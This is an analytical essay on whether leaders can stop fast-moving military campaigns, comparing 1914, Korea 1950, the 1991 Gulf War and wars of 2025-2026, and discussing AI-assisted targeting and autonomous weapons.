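Mobilising an army meant calling up reservists and moving them to the frontier by train. A single German corps needed 6,010 railway wagons in 280 trains, according to HistoryNet. Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. Because Russia would be slower to mobilise, the Germans planned to send seven of their eight armies west, mostly through Belgium, and defeat France before turning east. The plan could work only if Germany began moving soon after Russia did.

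A Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austrian throne on 28 June 1914. Austria-Hungary, with German support, threatened Serbia, and Russia backed the Serbs. On 24 and 25 July the Russian government decided on secret military preparations short of mobilisation. A few days later Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German General Staff, sent a memorandum to the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg (Moltke, *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*, 1914). He predicted that Austria would have to mobilise its whole army to protect itself from Russia, that Germany would have to support Austria, and that France would then join Russia's side. He also warned that Germany's position was getting worse by the day.

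Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. At 5 p.m. on 1 August the Kaiser ordered German mobilisation, instructing the army and navy to make ready "in accordance with the mobilization plans" (German History in Documents and Images, *The Kaiser's Order for German Mobilization*).

The Kaiser almost immediately tried to change those plans. Moltke described the scene in notes he wrote that November, which his widow published in *Erinnerungen* (1922). The palace called him back because the German ambassador in London had telegraphed that Britain would keep France out of the war if Germany did nothing hostile to France. The Kaiser said that they would simply deploy the whole army in the east. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. He said it had taken a year to prepare, and that changing it now would leave the Kaiser with a disorderly crowd of armed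 men without food. The Kaiser replied that Moltke's uncle, the field marshal who had defeated France in 1870, would have given him a different answer.

The Kaiser and Moltke compromised: the western deployment would go ahead, and Moltke could send troops east once it was complete. Berlin told London that it gladly accepted the British offer but could not change the deployment for technical reasons. The Kaiser also held back the division that was due to occupy Luxembourg, against Moltke's wishes. Late that evening, a telegram from King George V showed that the ambassador had misunderstood the British. The Kaiser then told Moltke, "Now you can do what you want," according to Historydraft's *Wrong Information*.

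The Kaiser kept a division waiting for hours, to the despair of his chief of staff, Moltke, but he couldn't turn the army round. Whether that was really impossible is still disputed. Hermann von Staab, the general in charge of military railways, was furious when he learned after the war that Moltke had called it impossible. In 1925 he published a book arguing that he could have moved four armies east in ten days. According to HistoryNet, his department practised rerouting trains every year. However, Staab was defending his department's reputation, and in 1913 the General Staff had stopped updating its separate plan for an eastern deployment.

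Moltke didn't ask Staab that evening, and nobody else in the room knew enough about the railways to contradict him. The Kaiser had also weakened his own position years earlier, when, as DW's *Helmuth von Moltke* recounts, Moltke accepted his post on the condition that the Kaiser would not intervene in military affairs. A president whose staff says that a fast air campaign can't change direction without chaos would have the same difficulty, unless someone outside the staff could check that claim.

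In *New Light on 1914?* (2017), a forum of historians and political scientists, Marc Trachtenberg assesses the larger claim about timetables. He accepts part of it, calling the argument that mobilisation cut the talks short "largely correct". Governments began to move towards a compromise in the last days of July 1914. At 3 a.m. on 30 July Bethmann Hollweg demanded that Austria accept a negotiated solution. On 31 July the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, was ready to tell France and Russia that Britain would stay out if they refused a reasonable German proposal, but by then Berlin was learning of Russia's general mobilisation.

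Trachtenberg rejects the idea that soldiers interrupted an independent, peaceful political process in 1914. Governments had started to bargain seriously only because military preparations had convinced them that war was close. They also knew what they were risking. The Russians hid their early measures because they expected Germany to react, and everyone understood that the German plan depended on speed. Trachtenberg thinks the crisis could easily have ended differently if the Russians had taken military steps more slowly and the British had acted faster politically.

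Other historians give accident an even smaller role. Dale Copeland, replying to Trachtenberg, argues that German leaders preferred a continental war in 1914 to facing a stronger Russia later. Jarausch (1969), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, quotes Bethmann Hollweg's later admission that it had been a preventive war "in a certain sense", which the generals had urged, arguing that Germany could still avoid defeat then but not two years later. Keir Lieber concludes in *The New History of World War I* that German leaders did not lose control of events.

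The evidence favours Trachtenberg over Taylor. The timetables left diplomats only a few days, but governments had adopted them in peacetime and knew roughly what they implied. A government that prepares only one way to open a war, with a thousand strikes on the first day, makes a similar choice. Trachtenberg's point about bargaining also applies to air campaigns, because the attacks that persuade an enemy to talk can leave too little time for the talks to succeed.

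### Korea, autumn 1950

When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, President Harry Truman sent American troops to push the invaders back across the 38th parallel, which had divided the two countries. On 15 September General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces, landed troops at Inchon, far behind the North Korean army. Within two weeks that army had collapsed, and Truman's administration had to decide whether to advance north of the parallel.

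On 27 September the Joint Chiefs of Staff authorised MacArthur to destroy the remaining North Korean forces north of the parallel, as long as neither the Soviet Union nor China had sent major forces into North Korea or announced that it would. He was to use only Korean ground troops near the Chinese and Soviet borders. Two days later the defence secretary, George Marshall, sent him a looser message, telling him to feel "unhampered tactically and strategically" in going north. MacArthur replied that he regarded all of Korea as open to his operations unless the enemy surrendered.

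In the early hours of 3 October, China's premier, Zhou Enlai, warned the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, that China would intervene if American troops crossed the 38th parallel. Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, thought that this was a bluff and that Panikkar was unreliable. American troops crossed within days. On 9 October the Joint Chiefs gave MacArthur still more latitude. If he met Chinese troops, he could keep fighting as long as he judged that he had a reasonable chance of success. MacArthur met Truman on Wake Island on 15 October and assured him that Chinese intervention was very unlikely. Chinese troops began crossing the Yalu four days later.

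On 24 October MacArthur dropped the ban on using American troops near the border. When the Joint Chiefs asked him why, he cited Marshall's message, and they did not press him further. The first Chinese attacks came the next day. In early November Chinese troops inflicted heavy losses on an American regiment at Unsan and then withdrew into the hills.

The lull that followed was the best chance to stop. Britain suggested a buffer zone south of the Yalu, which MacArthur compared to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. The National Security Council met on 9 November and left his orders unchanged. His headquarters believed there were at most about 70,000 Chinese soldiers in Korea, when there were roughly 300,000. MacArthur began what he thought was his final offensive on 24 November. The Chinese struck a day later and drove the UN forces out of North Korea by the end of the year. The war went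 on until July 1953 and ended close to where it had started.

MacArthur disobeyed his orders on one point, the ban on using non-Korean ground troops near the border, and the Joint Chiefs responded so mildly that his breach became policy. He and Washington agreed on the main aim of unifying Korea. Truman's government had decided to attempt it before American troops crossed the 38th parallel, and it never told MacArthur to stop.

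Richard Neustadt wrote in *Presidential Power* (1960) that by mid-November 1950 Marshall, Acheson and the Joint Chiefs were all worried about MacArthur's advance in Korea, but none of them went to Truman to ask for new orders. Marshall, a retired general, disliked interfering with a commander in the field. The Joint Chiefs had doubted the Inchon landing, and MacArthur had proved them wrong. Acheson later wrote that he and his colleagues had served the president badly. Officials might be similarly reluctant to question targeting software after a month of successful strikes, because their last doubts turned out to be mistaken.

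Historians disagree about whether a halt would have kept China out. Allen Whiting argued in *China Crosses the Yalu* (1960) that Beijing acted mainly because it feared for its security after its warnings had failed. Chen Jian, using Chinese sources in *China's Road to the Korean War* (1994), found that Mao Zedong had been leaning towards intervention since the summer and had wider revolutionary aims. But on 14 October Mao told Zhou that if the UN forces dug in around Pyongyang and Wonsan, near the narrow waist of the peninsula, Chinese troops would hold off attacking those cities for six months. Even if a halt there had not brought peace, it would probably have given diplomacy more time.

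### One hundred hours in 1991

In the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush stopped a campaign that was going better than planned. Iraq had seized Kuwait in August 1990, and the UN had authorised force to expel Iraqi troops. On 15 January 1991, Bush signed a directive that added the aim of destroying the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, as an effective fighting force. After more than five weeks of bombing, coalition ground forces attacked on 24 February, and the Iraqi army in Kuwait collapsed within three days.

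On 27 February General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Bush that the war was almost won. Aircraft had destroyed long columns of vehicles on the road from Kuwait City towards Basra, and Powell worried that further attacks would look like slaughter. Bush asked whether the war could end that day. Powell checked with the commander in Riyadh, General Norman Schwarzkopf, who agreed. That evening Bush announced that offensive operations would stop at midnight in Washington, 100 hours after the ground attack began.

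The troops received the order and obeyed it. American armoured divisions dropped a plan to encircle the remaining Iraqi forces the next day. The main exception came on 2 March, when an American division destroyed hundreds of vehicles in a retreating Iraqi column near the Rumaila oil field. Its commander, Major General Barry McCaffrey, said the Iraqis had fired first, but critics thought his response was far out of proportion.

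Bush and his advisers were partly wrong about the battlefield. Shortly before the decision, Schwarzkopf told reporters that the gate had closed on Iraq's army, although Iraqi troops were still escaping through Basra. He then chose the airfield at Safwan for the ceasefire talks, thinking American troops held it, and had to send some to take it from the Iraqis. *The Generals' War* (1995), by Michael Gordon and Bernard Trainor, cites a later CIA estimate that Iraq got about 840 tanks out, including some 365 of the Republican Guard's best. In March, Saddam Hussein used his surviving forces to crush uprisings in southern and northern Iraq.

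George H. W. Bush had achieved the aim that the UN had endorsed, and continuing the war would have killed more people and perhaps split the coalition. He still complained in his diary that there was "no battleship Missouri surrender", a reference to the ship on which Japan had surrendered in 1945. Large-scale fighting did not resume after the ceasefire, but no settlement followed. Sanctions and no-fly zones continued until the United States invaded Iraq in 2003.

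Bush could still stop the campaign, but its speed left him less well informed. The front moved faster than reports travelled, so the staff in Riyadh planned around positions that units had not yet reached. With software that showed every unit on one live map, Schwarzkopf would probably have avoided the mistake about Safwan, and Bush might have waited another day before stopping.

### Tests for momentum

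The word "momentum" is easy to apply in hindsight to any campaign that went on too long. To use it more precisely, an analyst can ask whether a leader with the authority to stop or restrain the forces ordered them to do so, whether the forces or their commanders resisted, and whether the resulting delay changed how the war went.

| Case | Order to stop or hold back | Resistance | Effect of the delay |
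|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1 August 1914 | The Kaiser asked to send the whole army east and held a division out of Luxembourg | Moltke refused to redirect the army, but the halt at Luxembourg held | Probably none, because the British offer was a misunderstanding and France was already mobilising |
| Korea, October–November 1950 | A ban on American troops near the border, but no order to stop | MacArthur dropped the ban and the Joint Chiefs accepted it | Probably large, because the advance exposed UN forces to a Chinese attack |
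| Gulf War, February 1991 | Bush ended the offensive | Almost none | Little delay to measure |

None of the three cases gets a yes on all three questions. A German general refused an order, but his refusal made little difference. In Korea the delay probably mattered a great deal, but no one had ordered a halt. Other episodes are also mixed. Johnson permitted the strikes near Hanoi in December 1966, and the Israeli commanders who kept moving after the October 1973 ceasefire had Kissinger's tacit consent.

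Three famous cases can't show how often momentum occurs, but they suggest that open disobedience is rare and that officials failing to speak up is a bigger danger. Officials who might have asked for a halt in November 1950 had weeks to do it. A campaign that strikes hundreds of targets a day gives them less time, and approving targets by category removes the daily meetings at which someone might have objected. The campaign could then continue without anyone disobeying an order, and historians could easily conclude that the leaders had wanted everything that happened.

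### Wars at machine speed

Every commander in the cases so far could at least understand an order to stop. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, worries about wars in which people could no longer give that order in time. *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his book *Four Battlegrounds*, describes how armies might hand more and more decisions to machines because the side that reacts faster survives. Chinese military writers call the end point, when combat moves too quickly for the human brain, a "singularity". Scharre warns that people might still choose whether to start a war but lose the ability to end it when they wish.

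In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre describes a possible war in which swarms of thousands of drones on each side respond to one another along an entire front. People would be like coaches on the sidelines, able to change the general instructions but not to intervene in a particular exchange. The nearest existing example is in finance, where trading programs react to one another within milliseconds and have caused sudden crashes. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to suspend trading when this happens. Scharre points out that war has no equivalent, because no one has the authority to make both sides pause.

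Scharre also worries about deliberately vague orders. A government in a crisis might tell a ship's captain to defend the ship but not to start a war. An experienced officer can work out roughly what that means, but Scharre doubts that an AI system would grasp the consequences in the same way. He thinks that a lot of autonomy would make a situation like the Cuban missile crisis more brittle.

Automatic air defence is the one small part of warfare that machines already control at speeds too fast for people to keep up with. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft by mistake. Scharre wrote in 2023 that he expects machines to control more of warfare over decades, and he called a loss of control over whole wars unlikely in the near or even the middle term. AI has improved quickly since then, so these changes could happen sooner than he expected.

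The campaign against Iran was much slower than an exchange between automated swarms would be. At 500 strikes a day, an order that took an hour to reach every American unit would have let through about 20 more strikes. Two swarms exchanging attacks once a second would complete 3,600 exchanges in that hour. Maven and similar systems speed up staff work, but people still decide what the campaign is for and can refuse to approve the next day's list. Brennan's account is consistent with this, since analysts still judge what the software recommends. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) also holds that the technology doesn't reduce the need for human judgement.

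Both views can be right, because they describe different weapons. Scharre's argument concerns autonomous weapons that fight each other and has little bearing on a one-sided campaign that sends aircraft against a list of targets. Such a campaign could still come to include autonomous strikes. If an enemy's launchers move within minutes, commanders will want to drop the approval step for strikes on them, and an order to stop would then not halt those strikes until someone switched the system off.

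*Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an essay in the Texas National Security Review, predicts that machine wars will be hard to stop for nearly the opposite reason. It argues that fear, honour and interest drive wars, and that because people remain in charge, leaders who can send machines instead of soldiers will find wars easier to start and harder to finish. On this account, leaders would be able to stop a war but would not want to. Korea fits this account better than Scharre's, since officials in Washington had the power to halt MacArthur but hoped he would win.

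### Whether reliance on AI wears down judgement

A leader who can stop a campaign also needs to judge when to stop it. Neil Renic, a lecturer in military ethics, argues in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (2026) that reliance on AI will weaken this judgement. He writes about the initial decision to use force, but a government in a long campaign repeatedly faces much the same decision.

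He begins with the data. A program that estimates the chance of success needs past cases to learn from, but success means different things in different wars, and often at different stages of the same war. For Ukraine it might mean retaking Crimea, recovering everything lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. Morale, will and luck also affect who wins, and nobody can measure them well. Leaders who rely on the estimate will therefore give too much weight to what can be counted.

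Renic is more concerned that the estimates could lead officials to stop asking what victory is meant to achieve. If NATO had possessed such a system in 2011, he suggests, it would have correctly predicted a quick defeat of Muammar Gaddafi's forces in Libya. That prediction would not have prompted anyone to plan for the state collapse that followed.

He also expects the tools to encourage action. People often prefer acting to waiting, even when waiting would serve them better, as goalkeepers do when they dive at penalties instead of standing still. A screen that keeps offering options can turn this preference into a habit. He cites as a warning the report that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each name from the Lavender system. He proposes keeping some "slack" in the process, meaning time that officials deliberately leave free for legal, political and moral argument.

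Renic concedes facts that count against his argument. Human leaders have a dismal record of judging their chances, and they have gone to war out of revenge, fear and frustration. A system without those emotions might sometimes restrain them. He also cites Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler, who think that AI analysis combined with human empathy could help leaders understand an opponent in a nuclear crisis. In his own example of Vietnam, American officials trusted body counts and other poor statistics without any AI, which weakens the claim that AI causes such misplaced trust. AI could still make the habit harder to break by producing better-looking statistics.

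Renic's evidence about AI itself is limited. The 20-second figure concerns intelligence staff who approved individual targets, not ministers who decided whether to continue a war, and the Israeli military disputes such accounts of how its analysts work. He does not measure whether leaders who use such systems make worse judgments than those who don't.

The end of the Gulf War supports his narrower point that more data doesn't settle the most important questions. A live map could have shown Bush how many tanks were escaping. But many of Bush's advisers wrongly expected the Iraqi army to overthrow Saddam after such a defeat. A tank count would have helped them only if they had also asked what Saddam could do with the tanks he had left.

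## Four recent wars compared

When Bush stopped the Gulf War in 1991, his staff built most target lists by hand. Four wars of the 2020s relied more on software, to very different degrees. India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, and Israel and Iran for twelve days that June. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and in early December the war still had no settlement. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine passed its fourth anniversary in February 2026 without a general ceasefire.

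| | India and Pakistan, May 2025 | Israel and Iran, June 2025 | US and Israel against Iran, from February 2026 | Russia and Ukraine, from February 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempo | A few dozen sites on each side in four days | About 75 Israeli targets a day | Over 1,000 American targets on day 1, then about 200 to 450 a day until April | No comparable count, but Russia launched over 800 drones in one night in 2025 |
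| Role of AI | Thinly documented | Israel used it to sift intelligence, to an unknown extent | Heavy American use of Maven | Heavy on both sides, mostly in detection and drone guidance |
| Attacker's aims | Punish militant groups | Cripple the nuclear and missile programmes | Destroy missiles and the navy, prevent a nuclear weapon, perhaps topple the government | Control territory and Ukraine's alignment |
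| Mediator | The US, though India denies it | The US and Qatar | Pakistan, later also Qatar and Oman | Turkey, later the US |
| Time to a ceasefire | 4 days | 12 days | 39 days | No general ceasefire in the first four years |
| Settlement | None | None, and war resumed after eight months | None; a memorandum in June collapsed | None in the first four years |

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On the night of 6–7 May Indian forces struck nine sites that India described as militant camps. India called the strikes "focused, measured and non-escalatory" and said it had not hit Pakistani military facilities. Sparing those facilities was the kind of simple limit Schelling thought an enemy could recognise.

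The limit lasted three days. Pakistan said it had shot down five Indian aircraft on the first night, and India later admitted losing some. India said Pakistan then sent 300 to 400 drones across the border in one night. Early on 10 May, India attacked several Pakistani air bases, including one near the headquarters that oversees Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and Pakistan attacked Indian bases. Pakistani officials announced a meeting of the body that controls the nuclear arsenal, but the defence minister then said no meeting was planned.

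At 3:35 p.m. Indian time that day, Pakistan's director of military operations telephoned his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to stop all firing at 5 p.m. Drones still appeared over Indian cities that evening, but by the next morning the front was mostly quiet. Their offices have had a direct line for decades, so they didn't need a courier or a third government to carry the terms, and 85 minutes between the call and the deadline was enough.

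President Trump announced the ceasefire as an American achievement. Pakistan thanked him, while India insisted that the two armies had arranged it between themselves. American officials had been calling both capitals. No settlement of the Kashmir dispute followed, and India kept the Indus Waters Treaty suspended.

There is little evidence of AI in the fighting. India's government credited an automated air-defence network called Akashteer with much of India's success against drones, and an Indian general said later that year that the army had used AI to combine sensor data and identify threats. The army has published little that would let outsiders check either claim. Both sides used loitering munitions, drones that circle an area until they find something to hit. None of this is comparable to the fast target list the Americans used in Iran.

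The fighting still escalated quickly. India went from striking militant camps to striking air bases in three days with only a few dozen targets, so the type of target mattered much more than the number. The time pressure came from missiles, short distances and nuclear weapons. The ceasefire was easier to reach because India, like Israel in its earlier Gaza campaigns, had a limited aim it could claim to have met, and because Pakistan could claim to have won the air battle.

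### Israel and Iran, June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. A House of Commons Library briefing, reposted in Tax Research UK's *The House of Commons Library on the Iran/Israel conflict* (2025), lists the targets as nuclear facilities, nuclear scientists and senior IRGC commanders. Israel called the attack pre-emptive. American and Iranian negotiators had planned to meet in Oman two days later, but did not.

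Israeli aircraft hit about 100 targets on the first day and around 900 over the war, by the Israeli military's count. That averages about 75 a day, less than a quarter of the later American rate. An Israeli intelligence official told AP that AI had helped staff search large amounts of data for people and sites to attack, work that had begun the previous October. Nobody has published how many of the 900 targets came from software.

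On 22 June American bombers dropped 14 of their largest bunker-busting bombs on Iran's enrichment sites. Iran answered the next day with 14 missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. Iran's security council said the number matched the number of American bombs, and Qatar and the Americans knew in advance that the missiles were coming. Trump read this as an offer to stop and thanked Iran for the warning. Within about six hours he announced a ceasefire. The two governments had no embassies in each other's capitals, but they exchanged a clear signal in less than a day during an air campaign, because a matching number and advance notice are hard to misread at any speed.

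The ceasefire then nearly failed on its first morning. The times below are in Israeli time and come mostly from the Israeli Prime Minister's Office.

| 24 June 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 1:00 a.m. | Trump announced the ceasefire |
| 3:00 a.m. | Israel bombed the centre of Tehran and said it had killed hundreds of security personnel |
| Shortly before 7:00 a.m. | An Iranian missile barrage killed four people in Beersheba |
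| 7:00 a.m. | The ceasefire took effect |
| 7:06 a.m. | Israel reported one missile from Iran, which Iran denied firing |
| 10:25 a.m. | Israel reported two more |

A ceasefire that starts hours after it is agreed gives both sides a last chance to strike. At Israel's average pace, a force could strike about 19 more targets in six hours, and at 500 a day it could strike 125. A faster force therefore needs a shorter gap between agreement and start, like the 85 minutes India and Pakistan allowed.

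### The aircraft that turned back

Israel's defence minister ordered retaliation for the three missiles, and Israeli jets were on their way to Iran when Trump left for a NATO summit that morning (Axios, *Trump successfully pressures Israel to scale back retaliation strike in Iran*, 2025). Trump told reporters he was unhappy with both countries and suggested that Iran might have fired by mistake. He then wrote on social media, "BRING YOUR PILOTS HOME, NOW!", and called Netanyahu.

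A senior Israeli official told Axios that Netanyahu refused to cancel the strike completely. Israel dropped a large number of targets from the plan and hit a single radar, which the Institute for the Study of War (2025) places at Babolsar, north of Tehran. Accounts differ on the order of events. According to Mediaite's *Barak Ravid Details Trump’s ‘Exceptionally Firm and Direct’ Call With Netanyahu*, Israeli officials said that aircraft had destroyed the radar before the call. The Israeli government's statement fits that version, since it mentions the radar first and the call afterwards. If that version is right, the call stopped the remaining strikes after the first target had been hit.

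On either account, aircraft already flying towards a defended country went home without attacking most of their targets. This is the best direct evidence from any of the four wars that leaders can halt an operation already under way. Trump had no authority over Israeli pilots, so he had to make his demand through Netanyahu, who partly resisted it, but the pilots obeyed.

The case is limited, though, because it involved one retaliatory mission, hours after a campaign had ended, and the US president gave it his personal attention. Aircraft crews can be ordered back in flight, but nobody could have recalled the Iranian missiles after launch. Still, the main difficulty that day was political. Netanyahu thought he had to answer a violation, and he would have faced the same pressure with a slower air force.

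The fast campaign brought a quick ceasefire but no settlement. Israel said it had achieved all its aims. International inspectors had estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, and after the bombing they could no longer verify where it was. The ceasefire held for eight months, until Israel attacked again, partly over Iran's nuclear programme.

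### Thirty-nine days to a truce, 2026

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026) gives the clearest chronology of the next war. The declared aims concerned Iran's missiles, navy and nuclear programme, but Trump also suggested that the attacks might help Iranians overthrow their government. Iran fired back at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states. It also attacked ships in the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's energy supplies, and shipping there almost stopped.

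On 21 March Trump threatened to destroy Iran's power plants unless it opened the strait. Two days later he postponed those strikes for five days, citing good talks, and then for another ten, according to ABC News' *7 times Trump said he'd launch devastating strikes on Iran* (2026). The rest of the campaign continued. At the average pace of those weeks, American forces would have hit more than 3,500 other targets between 23 March and 6 April. Trump could evidently exempt a whole category of target without pausing the other strikes, and Iran's leaders had to judge his offer while several hundred strikes a day were landing.

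Pakistan delivered a 15-point American plan on 25 March. Iran rejected it and asked instead for guarantees against future attacks, reparations and recognition of its sovereignty over the strait. On the morning of 7 April Trump wrote that "a whole civilization will die tonight". Ten hours later he announced a two-week ceasefire, brokered by Pakistan, that took effect on 8 April in Iran. The air campaign, which had been hitting about 220 targets a day, stopped on his order.

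Neither side published a text of the ceasefire, and they immediately disagreed about whether it covered Lebanon, where Israel was fighting the Iranian-backed group Hezbollah. Pakistan's prime minister said it did, but Netanyahu and Trump said it did not. Within hours, Israeli aircraft hit about 100 targets in Lebanon in ten minutes. Iran, which had let a few ships through the strait, stopped traffic again.

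Israel had announced that it would go on fighting in Lebanon, so spreading the 100 strikes over a week instead of ten minutes would probably have brought the same Iranian response a few days later. Agreeing on a text before announcing the truce would have helped more than a slower attack. The strikes are still the war's most visible example of attacks happening faster than diplomacy could respond, because no mediator could have clarified anything in ten minutes.

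### From Islamabad to the memorandum

Vice President JD Vance and an Iranian delegation led by Ghalibaf met in Islamabad on 11 and 12 April and talked for more than 20 hours without reaching an agreement. Vance said the Iranians had chosen not to accept American terms, while Iranian officials complained of "excessive" demands, according to DW. Ghalibaf said the Americans had failed to gain his delegation's trust.

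The main obstacle was Iran's uranium program. An April briefing by the Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that Washington wanted Iran to dismantle its nuclear facilities, give up enrichment and hand over its highly enriched uranium. Trump wrote that the two sides had agreed on most points except the nuclear one, which he called the only one that mattered. A later briefing by the Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that American and Iranian officials had also negotiated between April and June 2025 and in February 2026. Both times the talks stalled over enrichment, and American or Israeli attacks interrupted or followed them.

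From 13 April the US Navy blockaded ships going to or from Iranian ports, and on 21 April Trump extended the ceasefire indefinitely. Iran's closure of the strait and the US blockade each hurt the other side, and either could be lifted in a day. PBS's *Here's what to know about ceasefire negotiations between the U.S. and Iran* describes each side as waiting for the other to back down. Iran offered to reopen the strait if the blockade and the war ended, and to leave the nuclear programme for later. Trump wanted a broader deal that also covered missiles and Iran's support for armed groups.

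In early May the US Navy began escorting stranded ships out of the strait but stopped two days later, reportedly because Saudi Arabia would not let it use Saudi territory and airspace. On 18 May Trump told reporters he was planning a major attack, then called it off the next day. On 1 June Iran suspended talks because of an Israeli plan to attack Beirut, and Trump telephoned Netanyahu to get the attack postponed.

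Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum of understanding on 17 June, ten weeks after the ceasefire. They declared an immediate and permanent end to military operations on all fronts, including Lebanon. The United States agreed to lift the blockade and let Iran sell oil. Iran agreed to use its "best efforts" to give ships safe passage, free of charge for 60 days, and repeated that it would not build nuclear weapons. They left the harder issues, including enrichment, the existing uranium, an end to all sanctions and a $300 billion reconstruction plan, for a final deal that negotiators had 60 days to reach.

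### How the memorandum failed

The Americans lifted the blockade on 18 June and allowed oil sales three days later. Negotiators met at a Swiss resort on 21 June, just after Iran announced that it was closing the strait again and while Trump was repeating his threats (Pamuk, Graham and Ramadan, 2026, *US-Iran talks go into Day 2 after Trump threats, Hormuz closure*). The phrase "best efforts" left open who controlled the route. Tankers began using a southern lane close to Oman, outside the route Iran wanted to supervise, and Iranian forces attacked some of them.

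American aircraft struck Iran on 26 June, nine days after the signing. Both sides still sent delegations to Doha for talks on 30 June and 1 July, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026). A US official told RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says* that both had agreed to halt the attacks. In the usual sequence, according to ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026), Iran hit a merchant ship, the United States responded with limited strikes, and Iran then attacked a Gulf state allied with Washington. Each round added a new dispute to the talks in Doha.

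After more attacks on ships, the United States withdrew its permission for oil sales and launched extensive strikes on 7 July. The next day Trump declared the agreement "over", and that night American forces hit 90 targets across a wider area, including two bridges, according to Iran's foreign ministry. Washington restored the blockade on 14 July. On 17 July an Iranian strike on Jordan killed three American soldiers, and the exchanges continued until 23 July.

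Ninety targets in a night is about a quarter of the March average. The decisions that broke the agreement took days, and officials on both sides had time to call each other between decisions. But they had no agreed rule for the strait. By late July Oman and Qatar were trying to broker one, while Iran still insisted on a route under its control (Eichner and Ben Ari, 2026, *US and Iran seek Hormuz compromise as Trump keeps military option open*).

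### The strike called off in August

Late on Saturday 1 August, Trump wrote that he had agreed "to cancel the attack" on Iran at the request of Iran and other countries in the region, provided that he could quickly make a deal. White House officials told ABC News that the cancelled operation would have been a devastating strike on energy infrastructure. Trump said Israel had also agreed to hold back, and Iran did not immediately react, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump climbs down on Iran strikes after Tehran threats*. Days later, Iran denied that it was in talks on such a deal.

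The August decision, which people have cited as proof that a president can stop a large operation at the last moment, is weaker evidence of this than the events of June 2025. No published account reports that aircraft were in the air or missiles had been launched when Trump cancelled the plan, and presidents have always been able to cancel plans.

Trump's reasons are also uncertain. The Korean site iNews24 (2026) relays an Axios report that the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, phoned Trump to argue against the attack. Al-Monitor's *US military options narrow as Trump calls off Iran strikes* (2026) offers a less flattering explanation, that Washington had few good options left without risking major Iranian retaliation across the region. Both may be true, since the Saudis would have suffered much of that retaliation. In either case, Iran's remaining ability to do harm restrained the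 United States, and a faster targeting system would not have changed that unless it could also find the launchers.

By ABC News' count, it was the seventh time that Trump had threatened a devastating strike on Iran and then held off. A leader who shows that he can always stop gives the enemy a reason to wait. Suppose Iran's leaders started out thinking it equally likely that Trump was serious or bluffing, and that a serious president calls off half of the strikes he threatens while a bluffing one calls off nine in ten. After seven cancellations in a row, they would put the chance that he was serious at less than 2 percent. The real record was more mixed, because he had ordered the February and July attacks, and the threat of 7 April came ten hours before a ceasefire.

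### Stalemate into December

The memorandum's 60 days ran out on 17 August. An Iranian official told Reuters that Iran would not negotiate further unless the United States met all its terms within weeks, and that Iran would attack to break the blockade if diplomacy failed (The National, *US says Iran refusing concessions in back channel talks*, 2026). Iran and Oman had meanwhile agreed on a shipping route, which Egypt's foreign ministry hoped would reopen talks with Washington (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Trump responded by threatening to bomb Oman.

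On 19 August he announced what he called an "economic D-Day", and the Treasury began a new round of sanctions. The House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026) found around that time that the two governments were not talking at all. In early September they attacked each other again, almost as heavily as in July. Iran fired missiles at an American aircraft carrier and destroyers, and American forces attacked several Iranian oil tankers.

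Diplomacy picked up before the American midterm elections on 3 November. On election day, a senior Iranian official said the two sides were far from a deal, though Qatari mediators had just brought a draft to Tehran (Hafezi, 2026, *Iran-US deal still out of reach despite heightened diplomatic efforts*). Iran wanted its conditions on the strait met before nuclear talks began. American forces had struck air-defence missiles on the Iranian island of Qeshm the night before the elections. Trump's party lost badly, and a few days later he called new attacks "highly unlikely" if Tehran made progress (Salem, 2026, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*).

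A month later there was still no deal. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) describes the talks as stalled in early December, with the blockade in place and attacks on tankers continuing. On 4 December an American F-16 pilot had to eject over the Strait of Hormuz during an exchange of drones and missiles, on a day with very few strikes compared with March. CENTCOM preliminarily attributed the incident to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. On 6 December Araghchi told a Qatari television channel, "There is no trust." He said diplomacy was still possible, but that the Americans had broken off every negotiation by starting a war or violating what they had signed.

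### Tempo and its rivals in the Iran war

High tempo can't directly explain most of this. American forces struck hundreds of targets a day for 39 days, then far fewer for about eight months. The quiet from April to June produced the memorandum, which suggests that quiet helped. But it didn't produce a settlement, and the memorandum later failed over a shipping lane, so fast strikes were not the only thing keeping the two governments apart.

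The fast phase could still have done lasting damage. It killed the supreme leader and officials who had handled nuclear diplomacy, and it strengthened the IRGC's hold on policy. Iran also learned that an attacker could hit a thousand targets in 24 hours, in the same month that the two governments held talks. Iran's demand for guarantees fits the theory of commitment problems. But Trump spent two months moving forces into the region before the attack, so surprise depended as much on deception about his intentions as on software.

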